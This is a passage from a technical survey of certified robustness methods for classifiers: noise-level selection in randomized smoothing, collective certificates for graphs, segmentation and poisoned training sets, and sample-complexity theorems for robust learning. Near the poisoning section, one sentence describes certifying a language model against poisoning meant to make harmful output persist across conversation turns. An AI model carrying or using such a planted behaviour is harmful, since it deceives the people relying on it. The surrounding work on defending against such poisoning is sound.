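UCAN's generator could come close to this design, because the paper allows shifts of up to 1 in every pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifts this large can turn almost any image into any other. Training also rewards shifts that make the right class easier to recognize. The paper reports that the generator learned large shifts to compensate for strong noise, which kept objects recognizable.

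The published scores fall slowly as the radius grows. On MNIST, certified accuracy is 99 percent at radius zero and 97 percent at 2.25. On CIFAR-10, it falls from 85 to 65 percent over the same range, while the best earlier method in the comparison has 23 percent at 2.25. One would expect such flat curves if the shift did much of the classifying, but they don't prove that it did.

The versions with a valid inductive certificate gain much less. According to the paper, a pattern learned for the whole data set improves certified accuracy at a given radius only modestly. The fixed pattern improves it slightly or, on CIFAR-10, reduces it.

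The guarantee for the image-specific version is meaningful if someone computes the noise pattern from the clean image and delivers it securely to the classifier. For example, a camera could compute σ(x) and μ(x) and send them over a secure channel, while the image travels over a channel that an adversary can tamper with. But the two patterns contain twice as many numbers as the image, so it would be easier to send the image itself over the secure channel.

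### Trying the largest noise level first

UCAN's generator produces continuous values, and almost any perturbation changes them. The other methods choose σ from a short list, so a small perturbation may leave the choice unchanged.

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, use a list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Their system starts at the top:

1. Add noise with the largest σ and count the votes.
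2. If one class has more than half of them, return that class.
3. Otherwise, repeat with the next smaller σ.
4. If no class has a majority at any noise level, abstain.

Images that tolerate heavy noise get the large radii it allows. The system then tries the others with lighter noise, at which the classifier is more accurate. Nobody has to know the right σ in advance, and the system applies the same procedure to clean, perturbed and new images.

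An adversary can change the result in two ways. One is to take the majority away from the returned class at the noise level where the procedure stopped. The other is to create a majority for a wrong class at a larger noise level, so that the procedure stops too early. Jeong and Shin prove that the prediction is safe from both within

R = min(σ_kΦ⁻¹(p), the smallest value of σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − q)).

Here σ_k is the level where the procedure stopped, and p is a lower bound on the returned class's share at that level. The second term covers every larger level σ_j and every other class. If q is an upper bound on that class's share at σ_j, the second term is the distance the adversary needs to raise the share from q to one half.

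Suppose that at σ = 1.0, "ship" gets 40 percent of the votes for an image and "airplane" gets 35 percent. Neither has a majority, so the system goes on to σ = 0.5, where "ship" gets 90 percent. That vote alone would certify a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. But an adversary could raise the share of "airplane" at σ = 1.0 from 35 to 50 percent with a perturbation of 0.39, so the certified radius is 0.39. A majority for "ship" at σ = 1.0 would not change the label, because the system would return "ship" one step earlier.

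As this example shows, the noise level can change inside a certified ball as long as the label does not. This is consistent with Súkeník and colleagues' curse of dimensionality theorem, which applies when the certifier measures the vote at one noise level and must infer it at another. Multiscale smoothing instead measures the votes at every level down to the one where it stops.

The multiscale procedure is weak when a wrong class wins a majority at σ = 1.0, because it then never tries the lighter noise that might have given the right answer. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with constant noise of 1.0 was wrong without a majority on 43.8 percent of images and wrong with a majority on 7.6 percent. With the multiscale procedure, the first figure fell to 5.0 percent and the second rose to 14.5 percent. The lighter noise levels corrected most of the undecided cases but also produced some new wrong majorities.

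Jeong and Shin try to turn confident errors into undecided votes. In their base classifier, a diffusion model removes noise from each copy and an ordinary image classifier labels the result. They retrain the diffusion model with an extra penalty that applies when two noisy copies of a training image both get the same wrong label. The penalty pushes one of the two predictions away from that label, so a wrong class is less likely to win a majority. This reduced confident errors from 14.5 to 11.4 percent.

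Using the same diffusion model at every noise level also improved certified accuracy. At radius zero, the shared model reached 80.5 percent, while classifiers trained separately for each level reached 70.7 percent with one training method and 57.6 percent with another. Separately trained classifiers disagree more often, and one confident mistake at a high noise level ends the procedure.

On CIFAR-10, the retrained model with constant noise of 1.0 has a certified accuracy of 52.6 percent at radius zero, 36.7 percent at 0.5 and 8.8 percent at 2.0. Adding the multiscale procedure raises certified accuracy to 79.6 percent at radius zero and 40.5 percent at 0.5, and leaves it unchanged at 2.0. On ImageNet, the procedure alone raises certified accuracy from 30.6 to 69.0 percent at radius zero and from 12.6 to 14.6 percent at 2.0.

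The largest noise level at which a class wins a majority of the votes does not always give the largest certified radius, as Sun and colleagues point out. If the right class gets 55 percent of the votes at σ = 1.0 and 95 percent at σ = 0.5, the procedure stops at 1.0 and certifies a radius of 0.13, although constant noise of 0.5 would have certified 0.82.

### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Sun and colleagues (December 2025) train a network to choose the noise level and then certify its choice. They treat the noise levels on the list as classes. A smoothed classifier, the selector, picks one and returns a radius within which no perturbation can change that choice. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using the chosen noise level.

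The system certifies an image as follows:

1. Add noise with a constant standard deviation σ_e to the image, and let the selector vote on the noise level.
2. Compute the radius R_σ within which the selected level σ stays the same.
3. Add noise with standard deviation σ to the original image, and let the classifier vote on the label.
4. Compute the radius R_c from this vote with the standard formula.
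5. Return the label with the smaller of the two radii.

The smaller radius is valid by the theorem on locally constant noise, because neither σ nor the label changes within it. For example, if σ_e = 1.0 and the selector gives 80 percent of its votes to σ = 0.5, then R_σ = 0.84. If the classifier gives 99 percent of its votes to "ship" at σ = 0.5, then R_c = 1.16, and the final radius is the smaller of the two, 0.84.

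Both radii are estimates from random samples, and either may be too large. If the first fails with probability at most β and the second with probability at most α, then by the union bound the final certificate fails with probability at most α + β, even if the two votes use related noise. Sun and colleagues set both α and β to 0.0005, for a total of 0.001. With σ = 1 and 99,000 of 100,000 copies in agreement, this split reduces the classifier's radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877. They have also checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

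This certificate applies to the deployed classifier. The developer trains both networks before any test input arrives. The system stores nothing between inputs and runs the same steps on a perturbed image as on a clean one.

The drawback of certifying the choice is that the selector must be robust wherever the label is certified. Sun and colleagues set σ_e to the largest level on the list, 1.0, so that the selector's sampling limit does not cap the final radius. With this setting, the selector needs about 69 percent of the votes for one level to certify a radius of 0.5, and about 98 percent to certify a radius of 2.0. It must also choose under heavy noise, even when the best level for the image is 0.25.

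### Training the noise selector

The selector is trained on images paired with their best noise levels. Sun and colleagues create these pairs from the training set by estimating each image's certified radius at every level on the list. They use only 100 noisy copies per estimate, since using 1,000 or 10,000 made little difference to the final scores. They discard images whose radius is zero at every level.

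Choosing the wrong noise level reduces the certified radius more for some images than for others. In one of the paper's examples, noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 give one image radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, so only 0.5 is useful. Another image has radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the choice matters little. To account for this difference, the training target for each level is proportional to the exponential of its radius. The targets are 14, 71 and 14 percent for the first image and 32, 36 and 32 percent for the second. The selector learns to avoid choices that greatly reduce the radius, but it picks the best level somewhat less often.

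A second part of the training objective penalizes the selector if the noise levels it assigns vary between noisy copies of the same image, which increases R_σ. The penalty is stronger for images with a large classification radius, because a small R_σ would waste that radius. After training the selector, Sun and colleagues retrain the classifier on training images with the noise levels the selector assigns to them.

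Collecting the examples takes most of the computation. The entire training for CIFAR-10 took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. For ImageNet, collecting the examples alone took 42 hours on 128 processors.

### How well the inductive methods perform

The next table gives certified accuracy from Sun and colleagues' experiments, which use 10,000 noisy copies per image. The constant-noise columns use an existing diffusion model and classifier without retraining, whereas the multiscale and dual results come after retraining. On ImageNet, the list of noise levels contains only 0.5 and 1.0.

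| Data set | Radius | Constant σ = 0.5 | Constant σ = 1.0 | Multiscale | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 73.5% | 48.0% | 76.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 49.5% | 32.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 38.2% | 25.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.25 | 19.5% | 14.5% | 16.0% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
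| ImageNet | 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

The paper reports its main gains over multiscale smoothing as relative improvements. On CIFAR-10, these are 15.6 percent at radius 0.5 and 20.0 percent at 0.75, or 6.1 and 5.7 percentage points. On ImageNet, they are 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 percent at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 points. Multiscale smoothing is still better at radius zero on both data sets, and it is 8.2 points better at radius 2.0 on ImageNet, where the selector would need a nearly unanimous vote.

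A harder baseline, constant noise of 0.5, beats Dual Randomized Smoothing at every radius in the table up to 1.5, by up to 4.4 points and without any retraining. But with 10,000 noisy copies, this noise level cannot certify a radius above about 1.6, so it scores zero at 2.0, where the dual method certifies 6.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 17.0 percent of ImageNet images. Constant noise of 1.0 also reaches that radius, but it scores 18 to 23 points lower than the dual method at radius zero. The benefit of choosing σ for each image is therefore a single classifier that works over the whole range of radii. A developer who cares about only one radius can do as well or better with a constant σ in most rows of the table.

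Adding noise levels to the list can lower certified accuracy. Before the networks are retrained, the list 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 gives a certified accuracy of 41.3 percent at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Adding 0.75 lowers this to 35.0 percent, while using only 0.25 and 0.5 raises it to 48.4 percent. Sun and colleagues suggest that a longer list makes the best level harder to identify and the choice harder to certify. The shorter list also has a lower maximum, so the selector can work with noise of 0.5, but no inputs are certified at radius 1.75 or above.

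Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 14.1 seconds with constant noise and 22.6 seconds with Dual Randomized Smoothing, an increase of 60 percent. Multiscale smoothing takes 20.2 seconds on average, but up to 42 seconds for an image that goes through all three noise levels.

The theorem allows the classifier to be a different network at each noise level. The selected level is constant within R_σ, so the network assigned to that level stays in use too. Sun and colleagues tested this with one network specialized for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0, and the combined system improved when they substituted stronger specialists. They propose extending the idea to networks with other kinds of certificates. The selector would then choose a network for each image, and the final radius would again be the smaller of the selector's radius and the chosen network's.

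## Certifying all predictions on a fixed test set together

The certificates described so far cover one prediction at a time. Counting the certified predictions gives a total that holds even if the adversary attacks each prediction with a different perturbation. Often, however, the adversary must use the same perturbation for all of them. A change to a citation network changes the graph used to classify every paper in it, a change to a photograph can affect the labels of all its pixels, and all of a model's predictions depend on the same poisoned training set.

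A collective certificate can guarantee the robustness of more predictions if the developer knows in advance which ones matter. Unlike memorizing the clean graph, this method leaves the classifier unchanged and only counts more accurately the predictions an adversary can change.

### Two ways to count stable predictions

Let T be the fixed set of predictions, B the set of perturbed inputs the adversary may choose from, and f_n(x) the nth prediction on the clean input x. The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A collective certificate is a lower bound on

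min over x′ in B of Σ 1[f_n(x′) = f_n(x)],

where the sum runs over the predictions in T. Counting pointwise certificates gives a lower bound on

Σ (min over x′ in B of 1[f_n(x′) = f_n(x)]).

The first quantity is never smaller than the second, because each term is at least as large as its own minimum, whichever x′ the adversary chooses. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) notes that both kinds of certificate assume the same adversary. The pointwise count is lower only because it allows the adversary to use the whole budget again on each prediction.

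Suppose a model predicts the topics of three papers in a citation network, and each prediction flips only if one particular edge is deleted, with a different edge for each paper. An adversary who may delete one edge can flip any one of the predictions, so pointwise certificates guarantee none of them. But a single deletion can't flip more than one, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least two will stay the same. If the adversary may delete two edges, it guarantees at least one.

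The certificate cannot specify which two predictions will stay unchanged, because that depends on which edge the adversary deletes. Deleting edge 1 leaves predictions 2 and 3 unchanged, while deleting edge 2 leaves 1 and 3 unchanged. A certificate that specified 2 and 3 in advance would be false, since the adversary can flip either one. The guarantee is useful to an analyst who wants to know how many papers a field produces, but not to the author of one of those papers.

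The gain also disappears if the attacker can carry out all the attacks within the budget. For example, if deleting the same edge flipped all three predictions, both bounds would be zero.

### Combining pointwise certificates on a graph

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, which first appeared in 2021, show that attacks on a graph network often do compete. In a network with two layers, a prediction depends only on the node itself, its neighbors and their neighbors. This region is the node's receptive field, and changes outside it have no effect on the prediction. For a single type of change, such as deleting node features, the method works as follows:

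1. For each node n, use an existing pointwise certificate to find p_n, the smallest number of changes against which it gives no guarantee.
2. Let the adversary distribute a budget of r changes over the graph, and count only those inside n's receptive field against p_n.
3. Find the distribution that brings the most receptive fields to their limits.
4. Subtract the number of predictions lost in this way from the size of T.

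Step 2 is valid because restoring everything outside the receptive field to its clean state would not affect the prediction, and the pointwise certificate covers the restored graph. If b_m is the number of changes at node m, and t_n is 1 for a lost prediction and 0 otherwise, step 3 is the following problem:

maximize Σ t_n, subject to Σ b_m ≤ r and, for every n, Σ b_m (over n's receptive field) ≥ p_n t_n.

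If the adversary can make several types of change, each p_n becomes a list of combinations that the pointwise certificate doesn't cover.

The exact problem is slow to solve because all its variables must be whole numbers. On the Cora graph, solving it took up to 94 hours, even though no budget exceeded 12 changes. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow fractions, so the adversary can make half a change or cause half a loss. These extra options can only lower the guarantee, so it remains valid, and solving the relaxed problem usually takes seconds or minutes. Where they could compute both versions, the relaxation reduced the certified share by at most 4.3 percent.

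The relaxed bound can still fall below the pointwise count. Suppose 100 predictions share a receptive field and each has p_n = 2. Against one change, pointwise certificates guarantee all 100, but the relaxed problem counts each as half lost and guarantees only 50. Setting t_n to 0 for every prediction that has a pointwise certificate at the full budget prevents this.

### What the Citeseer figure means

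The best-known result of this method is an increase from 7 to 351 in the average number of certifiable feature perturbations on Citeseer. The exact figures are 7.18 and 351.73, for a smoothed GCN and an adversary who deletes node features anywhere in a graph of 2,110 papers. If ω(r) is the share of test nodes that the method certifies against r deletions, the reported average is

Σ r ω(r) / Σ ω(r).

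The figure of 351 deletions is an average over budgets, with each budget weighted by the share of nodes certified at it. It does not mean that a typical prediction withstands 351 deletions in its own neighborhood. Spread over the graph, 351 deletions amount to one for every six papers, but a pointwise certificate must cover the case where all of them fall in the same receptive field.

A long tail can also raise the average a lot. If a method certified every node against up to 14 deletions and none beyond that, the average would be 7. If it also certified one node in ten against every budget from 15 to 700, the average would be about 295, even though nine in ten nodes gained nothing. The full curve of certified shares is therefore more informative than the average. On Citeseer, that curve lies well above the pointwise curve, so the improvement is real.

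The method also works with other pointwise certificates. With a pointwise certificate for added features, the average on Citeseer rose from 17.12 to 971.36. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) found that tighter pointwise certificates also improve the collective result. Its pointwise certificates covered no Citeseer nodes for budgets above 150, while the collective certificate still covered some at 1,000.

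### When the adversary can add edges

Locality no longer holds if the adversary can add edges, because new edges extend the receptive fields. In a two-layer network, the adversary can bring any node into the receptive field of any other. Schuchardt and colleagues must then treat every prediction as dependent on the whole graph, so their method has no advantage over counting pointwise certificates.

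In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) certify predictions together against an adversary who adds a limited number of new nodes, each with a limited number of edges. Their smoothed classifier randomly deletes nodes and edges before each vote, so information from an added node may not reach a given target node. They assume that the adversary controls the vote whenever it does. A prediction is therefore safe if the probability that information from any added node reaches the target is less than half the gap between the vote shares of the two leading classes.

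For example, suppose information gets through a direct link with probability 0.1 and the gap is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.45. Counting only direct links, five give a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 and six give 0.47, so the adversary must use six links on this target. Those links can't be used on other targets, although they may also affect this target's neighbors. Lai and colleagues express this trade-off as a relaxed optimization problem much like the earlier one. With added nodes equal to 5 percent of the graph, the certified share on Citeseer rose from 0 to 81.2 percent, and the calculation took less than a minute.

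### Different noise for different outputs

In image segmentation, a network labels every pixel, and each label may depend on the entire image, so strict receptive fields are of little use. Ordinary smoothing certificates are also of little use, because all the labels share the same clean input and their certified regions are therefore balls around the same center.

Suppose three pixels have certified radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the adversary may use a perturbation of size 0.5. A perturbation of that size in any direction leaves the first two balls at once, so the collective bound guarantees only one stable label, the same as the pointwise count. The adversary may need a different perturbation to change each of the first two labels, but the bound cannot account for this because the balls contain no information about direction.

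Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, add this information by using different noise for each output. To label a pixel, their method adds little noise near it, where the important content usually is, and more noise farther away. If σ_{n,d} is the noise level that output n uses for input value d, and p_n is its vote share, the certificate covers every perturbation δ with

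Σ (δ_d/σ_{n,d})² < (Φ⁻¹(p_n))².

This is an ellipsoid like the one in UCAN. But the noise pattern depends on pixel position, not image content, so a deployed system uses the same pattern for the clean and the perturbed image.

For example, an image might have one label for its left half and one for its right half. Each label uses noise of 0.25 in its own half and 1.0 in the other, and Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 for both. If the perturbation has size a on the left and b on the right, the left label is safe when 16a² + b² < 4 and the right label when a² + 16b² < 4. A perturbation of 0.5 in one half is enough to violate one of these conditions. An adversary can violate both only if 17(a² + b²) ≥ 8, which requires a total size of at least 0.69. Between 0.5 and 0.69, pointwise certificates guarantee neither label, while the collective certificate guarantees that at least one label will not change.

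Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on 100 photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard segmentation data set, dividing each image into 15 cells. With noise between 0.15 and 1.0, counting the pointwise certificates gave no guarantees beyond a perturbation size of 0.45. Solving the collective problem for the same certificates extended them to 1.15.

The drawback of localized smoothing is that each of the 15 cells needs its own noisy images, so the network must process 15 times as many as with uniform smoothing. When both methods used 10,240 samples per pixel, localized smoothing gave a better combination of segmentation quality and certified radius for the more accurate models. When uniform smoothing was also allowed 15 times as many images, it was better over most of the range. On Citeseer, however, localized smoothing beat uniform smoothing with the same total number of samples. Like any collective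 certificate built on smoothing, localized smoothing also needs all its pointwise certificates to be true simultaneously, which requires a correction such as the union bound.

### One poisoned training set for every prediction

The test inputs in a poisoning attack may be unrelated, but the predictions on them all depend on the same training set, which the adversary has altered.

In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) study bagging, in which the classifiers' training subsets may overlap. Bagging generalizes the voting scheme that Gosch, Chen and colleagues use on graphs. To compute the certificate, Chen, Li and colleagues assume that the adversary fully controls every classifier whose subset contains an altered example, then search for the choice of altered examples that changes the most test predictions.

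Suppose five classifiers vote between A and B on three images, and A wins each vote by 3 to 2. Classifiers 1, 2 and 3 vote for A on the first image, classifiers 3, 4 and 5 on the second, and classifiers 1, 2 and 4 on the third. An adversary who controls one classifier can flip any one of these results, so pointwise certificates guarantee none of them. But no classifier belongs to all three majorities, so at least one prediction stays the same.

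When subsets are drawn at random, one training example may appear in many of them and affect many votes. Chen and colleagues therefore assign examples to subsets by a fixed rule, as Gosch, Chen and colleagues do, and in their main image experiments each inserted or deleted example affects only one classifier. With 50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and five insertions or deletions, pointwise certificates guarantee 7,268 of 10,000 test predictions, compared with none for random subsets. The best collective certificate guarantees 7,854.

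This gain of about 6 percentage points is much smaller than the gains on graphs. Deleting a word in a citation network affects only nearby papers, but a poisoned classifier votes on every test image. An attacker has to choose between images only to the extent that their majority votes come from different classifiers.

The gain can be larger when the adversary flips training labels on a graph. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) compute the exact worst case for infinitely wide networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. When the adversary may flip four of the 20 training labels in a two-class version of Cora-ML, no prediction of any graph network they tested is stable against every attack, but any single attack leaves more than 40 percent of the predictions unchanged. Collective certificates can also change which model looks best. When the adversary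 may flip two labels, the network APPNP has the highest pointwise score, while a simplified GCN has the highest collective score.

An adversary may also need to change several predictions for an attack to succeed. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) considers a poisoned language model whose harmful output must persist over several turns of a conversation. Its collective certificate concerns how much poisoned data an adversary needs to succeed in every turn. In the example with three papers, an adversary who needs to flip all three predictions would fail with a budget of two edges, even though each prediction is vulnerable on its own.

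### Why separately perturbed images gain nothing

In the usual image benchmark, the adversary can perturb each test image separately with the full budget. If the classifier also handles each image separately, the best attack on the whole set combines the best attacks on the individual images. The minimum number of correct predictions on the set is then the sum of the minima for each image, so counting pointwise certificates is the right way to certify the set. Knowing the test images in advance does not improve this bound.

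Requiring the adversary to add the same perturbation δ to every image would not by itself change this for ordinary smoothing certificates. The certificate for each image covers all δ smaller than its radius, so any δ of size ε lies outside every certified region with a radius of ε or less. These regions are again balls around a common center, here δ = 0, so the collective count equals the pointwise count.

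### Adding predictions to the set

If the developer adds one prediction to T and the adversary's options stay the same, the exact collective guarantee stays the same or rises by one. The guaranteed share can rise or fall. In the example with three papers and a budget of one edge, the guarantee is two out of three. Adding a fourth paper that depends on a fourth edge raises it to three out of four. If the fourth paper depends on edge 1 instead, deleting that edge flips two predictions, so the guarantee is two out of four.

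Removing predictions can make the guarantee useless. A certificate that at least 80 of 100 predictions survive allows up to 20 to fail, and a user who later selects 20 of the 100 may have selected exactly those. The developer must recompute the certificate for the smaller set.

Certifying separate groups and adding the results is always valid, but it lets the adversary use a different attack on each group. Splitting the three papers into a pair and a single paper gives 1 + 0 = 1 instead of 2, and three groups of one give the pointwise count of 0. Chen and colleagues use groups because the full problem on CIFAR-10 is too large to solve exactly. Within their time limit, the solver could guarantee only 7,428 predictions for the whole test set, so the 7,854 comes from adding the results for smaller groups.

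The exact guaranteed share for a full set is at least as high as the average over its random subsets, because an adversary can tailor the attack more closely to a smaller set. Sabanayagam and colleagues computed their collective results on random samples of 50 nodes, since larger sets make their problem harder to solve. The exact share for all the test nodes would therefore, on average, be at least as high as for these samples.

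For poisoning, a collective score can also support a claim about new inputs. If training is reproducible, each poisoned training set leads to one fixed model. Among these models, the one with the lowest population accuracy still has a test accuracy at least as high as the certified accuracy, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its test accuracy is likely to exceed its population accuracy. With 10,000 independent test images, the one-sided margin at 95 percent confidence is √(ln 20/20,000), or 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues certify 6,147 correct CIFAR-10 predictions against five insertions or deletions. If the test images played no part in development, then at the same confidence level the model would classify at least about 60 percent of future images correctly after any one such attack.

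On a graph, a new node may add edges and change the receptive fields of existing nodes. The old certificate then applies only to the previous graph, and the developer has to compute a new certificate for the old predictions as well as the new prediction.

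## Whether seeing the test inputs makes robust learning easier

A certificate proves that some of a trained classifier's predictions are stable. An earlier question is how many labeled examples a learner needs to produce a classifier that is both correct and stable. In the perturbed-batch case, the learner can also use the test inputs, but only after the adversary has altered them. Between 2021 and 2026, the best available theorems suggested that seeing these inputs might exponentially reduce the number of labeled examples needed. New theorems for inductive learners removed that apparent advantage in August and September 2026.

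These theorems concern binary classification with a fixed class H of candidate classifiers, called hypotheses. The adversary may move an input by at most γ. The usual measure of failure is the robust risk, the probability that the classifier mislabels a fresh example under some permitted perturbation.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d measures how flexible H is. It is the largest number of inputs that hypotheses in H can label in every possible way. Suppose H consists of the classifiers that cut the number line at some point and label everything to the left A and everything to the right B. They can give a single point either label, but with two points they can never label the left one B and the right one A, so d is 1. For linear classifiers through the origin in N dimensions, d is N. Without an adversary, the number of examples needed for a given error rate grows in proportion to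 d.

### A learner that uses the perturbed batch

Montasser and colleagues propose a transductive learner that is simple to state. It receives n labeled training examples and n perturbed test inputs, and it picks any hypothesis in H that meets two conditions:

1. Around every training input, the hypothesis gives the correct label to everything within γ.
2. Around every test input received, the hypothesis gives the same label to everything within γ.

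The second condition requires only stability, because the learner does not know the correct labels. Stability is enough because the clean version of each test input lies within γ of the perturbed version, so the hypothesis gives both the same label. Every mistake on the perturbed batch is therefore also a mistake on the clean batch, which the learner never sees. The adversary has no influence over the clean batch, so the rest of the proof is a classical argument about random draws.

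Imagine drawing 2n clean examples and splitting them at random into a training half and a test half. By a standard result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, hypotheses in H can label the 2n inputs in at most about (2n)^d different ways. Consider one such labeling with s mistakes in total. The learner can choose it only if the training half contains none of them, and a random split puts all s mistakes in the test half with probability at most 2^(−s). The probability that any labeling with s or more mistakes gets through is thus at most (2n)^d × 2^(−s). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong labels in the batch is at most

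(d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

Montasser and colleagues write the logarithm without a base, but the factor 2^(−s) requires base 2. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the first term is 10 × 14.29 / 10,000, or 1.43 percent. Natural logarithms would give 0.99 percent, which the proof does not support. With δ = 0.05, the full bound is 1.47 percent, or at most 147 wrong labels in 10,000.

The bound holds for every permitted perturbation and every hypothesis that meets the two conditions. The adversary therefore gains nothing from knowing in advance which hypothesis the learner will pick, and the defender needs no secret random numbers. The adversary may also perturb the training inputs, as long as their labels stay intact, because Condition 1 covers everything within γ of the training input received, including its clean version.

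Montasser and colleagues also prove a version in which a smaller number can replace d. This number is based only on labelings that a hypothesis can keep constant over whole balls of permitted perturbations, so it depends on the adversary's options as well as the flexibility of H.

### The price is a radius twice as large

The theorem assumes that some hypothesis in H is correct at every point within 2γ of every clean input. The inductive theorems known in 2021 assumed this only within γ. Condition 2 requires the extra distance because the adversary may already have moved the input by γ, and the hypothesis must then be stable for another γ around the input's new position. The same doubling arises when a deployed system accepts only predictions with a certified radius above the adversary's limit.

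Suppose all clean A inputs are at 0 on the number line, all clean B inputs are at 3, and γ is 1. A cut at 1.5 classifies every permitted perturbation correctly. If the adversary moves the A inputs in the test batch to 1 and the B inputs to 2, condition 2 requires a single label from 0 to 2 and a single label from 1 to 3. These ranges overlap, so every point from 0 to 3 must have the same label, which contradicts the training data. The learner therefore finds no hypothesis that meets both conditions, even though the cut at 1.5 makes no errors against this adversary. If the clean B inputs were at 5, a cut at 2.5 would meet both conditions.

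When no hypothesis meets the conditions exactly, the learner picks the one that comes closest. Its error is at most twice the best robust risk at radius 2γ, plus a term of order √(d/n). In the example with inputs at 0 and 3, half of them A, the best risk at radius 2 is 50 percent, because any cut fails on at least one class. The bound is then 100 percent, which guarantees nothing, even though the best risk at radius 1 is zero.

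Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy on ImageNet falls between radii 0.5 and 1.0, which suggests that the difference between the two radii can be considerable for photographs.

### Why the learner does not become an inductive one

Without an adversary, a developer can turn any transductive learner into an inductive one. The developer sets aside half the training examples and removes their labels. When a new input arrives, the system shuffles it in with these unlabeled examples, runs the transductive learner on the whole batch, and returns only the new input's label. Because all the inputs in the batch are random draws in a random order, the new one is as likely to be mislabeled as any other, so its probability of error equals the average error on a batch.

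Montasser and colleagues explain that this fails when an adversary perturbs the new input. The transductive theorem concerns a batch in which the adversary has chosen every perturbation based on the whole batch. The developer has only clean inputs to batch with the new one and does not know how the adversary would have perturbed them. The developer may leave them clean, but the adversary then knows which input counts and can focus the attack on it.

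A bound of 1.43 percent allows 143 mistakes in a batch of 10,000 but does not limit which inputs they are. The adversary could make the new input one of the 143 every time, so the inductive system would be wrong on every attacked input while the transductive bound still held. In a true transductive attack, the adversary has to cause many mistakes with one batch, which the learner sees in full. The two settings differ in the same way as a pointwise count and a collective certificate.

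Any inductive learner can be used in the transductive setting, because a transductive learner can ignore the test inputs during training. Transductive learning is therefore never harder than inductive learning, but in 2021 it was not known whether it was much easier.

### An inductive learner with the same rate

The obvious inductive method is robust empirical risk minimization, which picks the hypothesis in H that an adversary could make mislabel the fewest training examples. Adversarial training approximates this in practice. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that the method can fail even when d is 1, and that for some classes every proper learner, meaning one that has to return a member of H, can fail.

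They also found an improper learner that always works, but their bound on the number of examples was proportional to d × d*, up to logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension d* reverses the roles of inputs and hypotheses. It is the largest number of hypotheses whose labels can form every possible pattern as the input varies. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 for d = 10. The method also needed on the order of n^d runs of robust minimization, which is 10⁴⁰ for d = 10 and n = 10,000.

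Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, remove the factor d*. If some hypothesis in H is correct within γ of every clean input, their inductive learner reaches a robust risk of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of examples of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Here ε is an error rate, and the benchmark uses the original radius γ without doubling it. No learner can improve on this order for all distributions, because ordinary learning, the special case in which the adversary can't change anything, already requires that many examples. When no hypothesis is perfect, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the best robust risk at radius γ.

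The method is called binomial bagging:

1. Keep or drop each of the m training examples by the toss of a fair coin.
2. Run robust minimization on the examples kept.
3. Do this for every one of the 2^m possible subsets.
4. Label a new input by a majority vote of the resulting hypotheses.

Voting helps because a single hypothesis may be correct around all its training examples and still misclassify some point within the adversary's reach of almost every new input. The adversary sees the hypothesis and moves the input to that point. But hypotheses trained on different subsets tend to make their errors in different places, and to defeat the vote the adversary needs one perturbed input that at least half of them misclassify.

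The proof removes each training example in turn, trains the vote on the rest, and lets the adversary attack the removed example. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that the adversary can succeed on at most 60d of the m examples. For each of the q successes, the proof records a perturbed input that defeats the vote.

1. At least half the subsets that omit a given example produce a hypothesis that is wrong at its recorded input. Half of all subsets omit the example, so at least a quarter of all subsets are wrong there.
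2. An average hypothesis is therefore wrong at a quarter or more of the q recorded inputs. It follows that at least one subset in 16 produces a hypothesis that is wrong at a fifth or more of them.
3. The hypotheses in H can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on the recorded inputs, where e is about 2.718 and q is larger than d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from a share of at least 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.
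4. A hypothesis trained on an example is correct at every permitted perturbation of it, including the recorded one. A subset can produce this pattern only if it omits every example on which the pattern has an error, and at most a share of 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do so.

Steps 3 and 4 together give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d. For a fixed d, the left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot exceed 60d.

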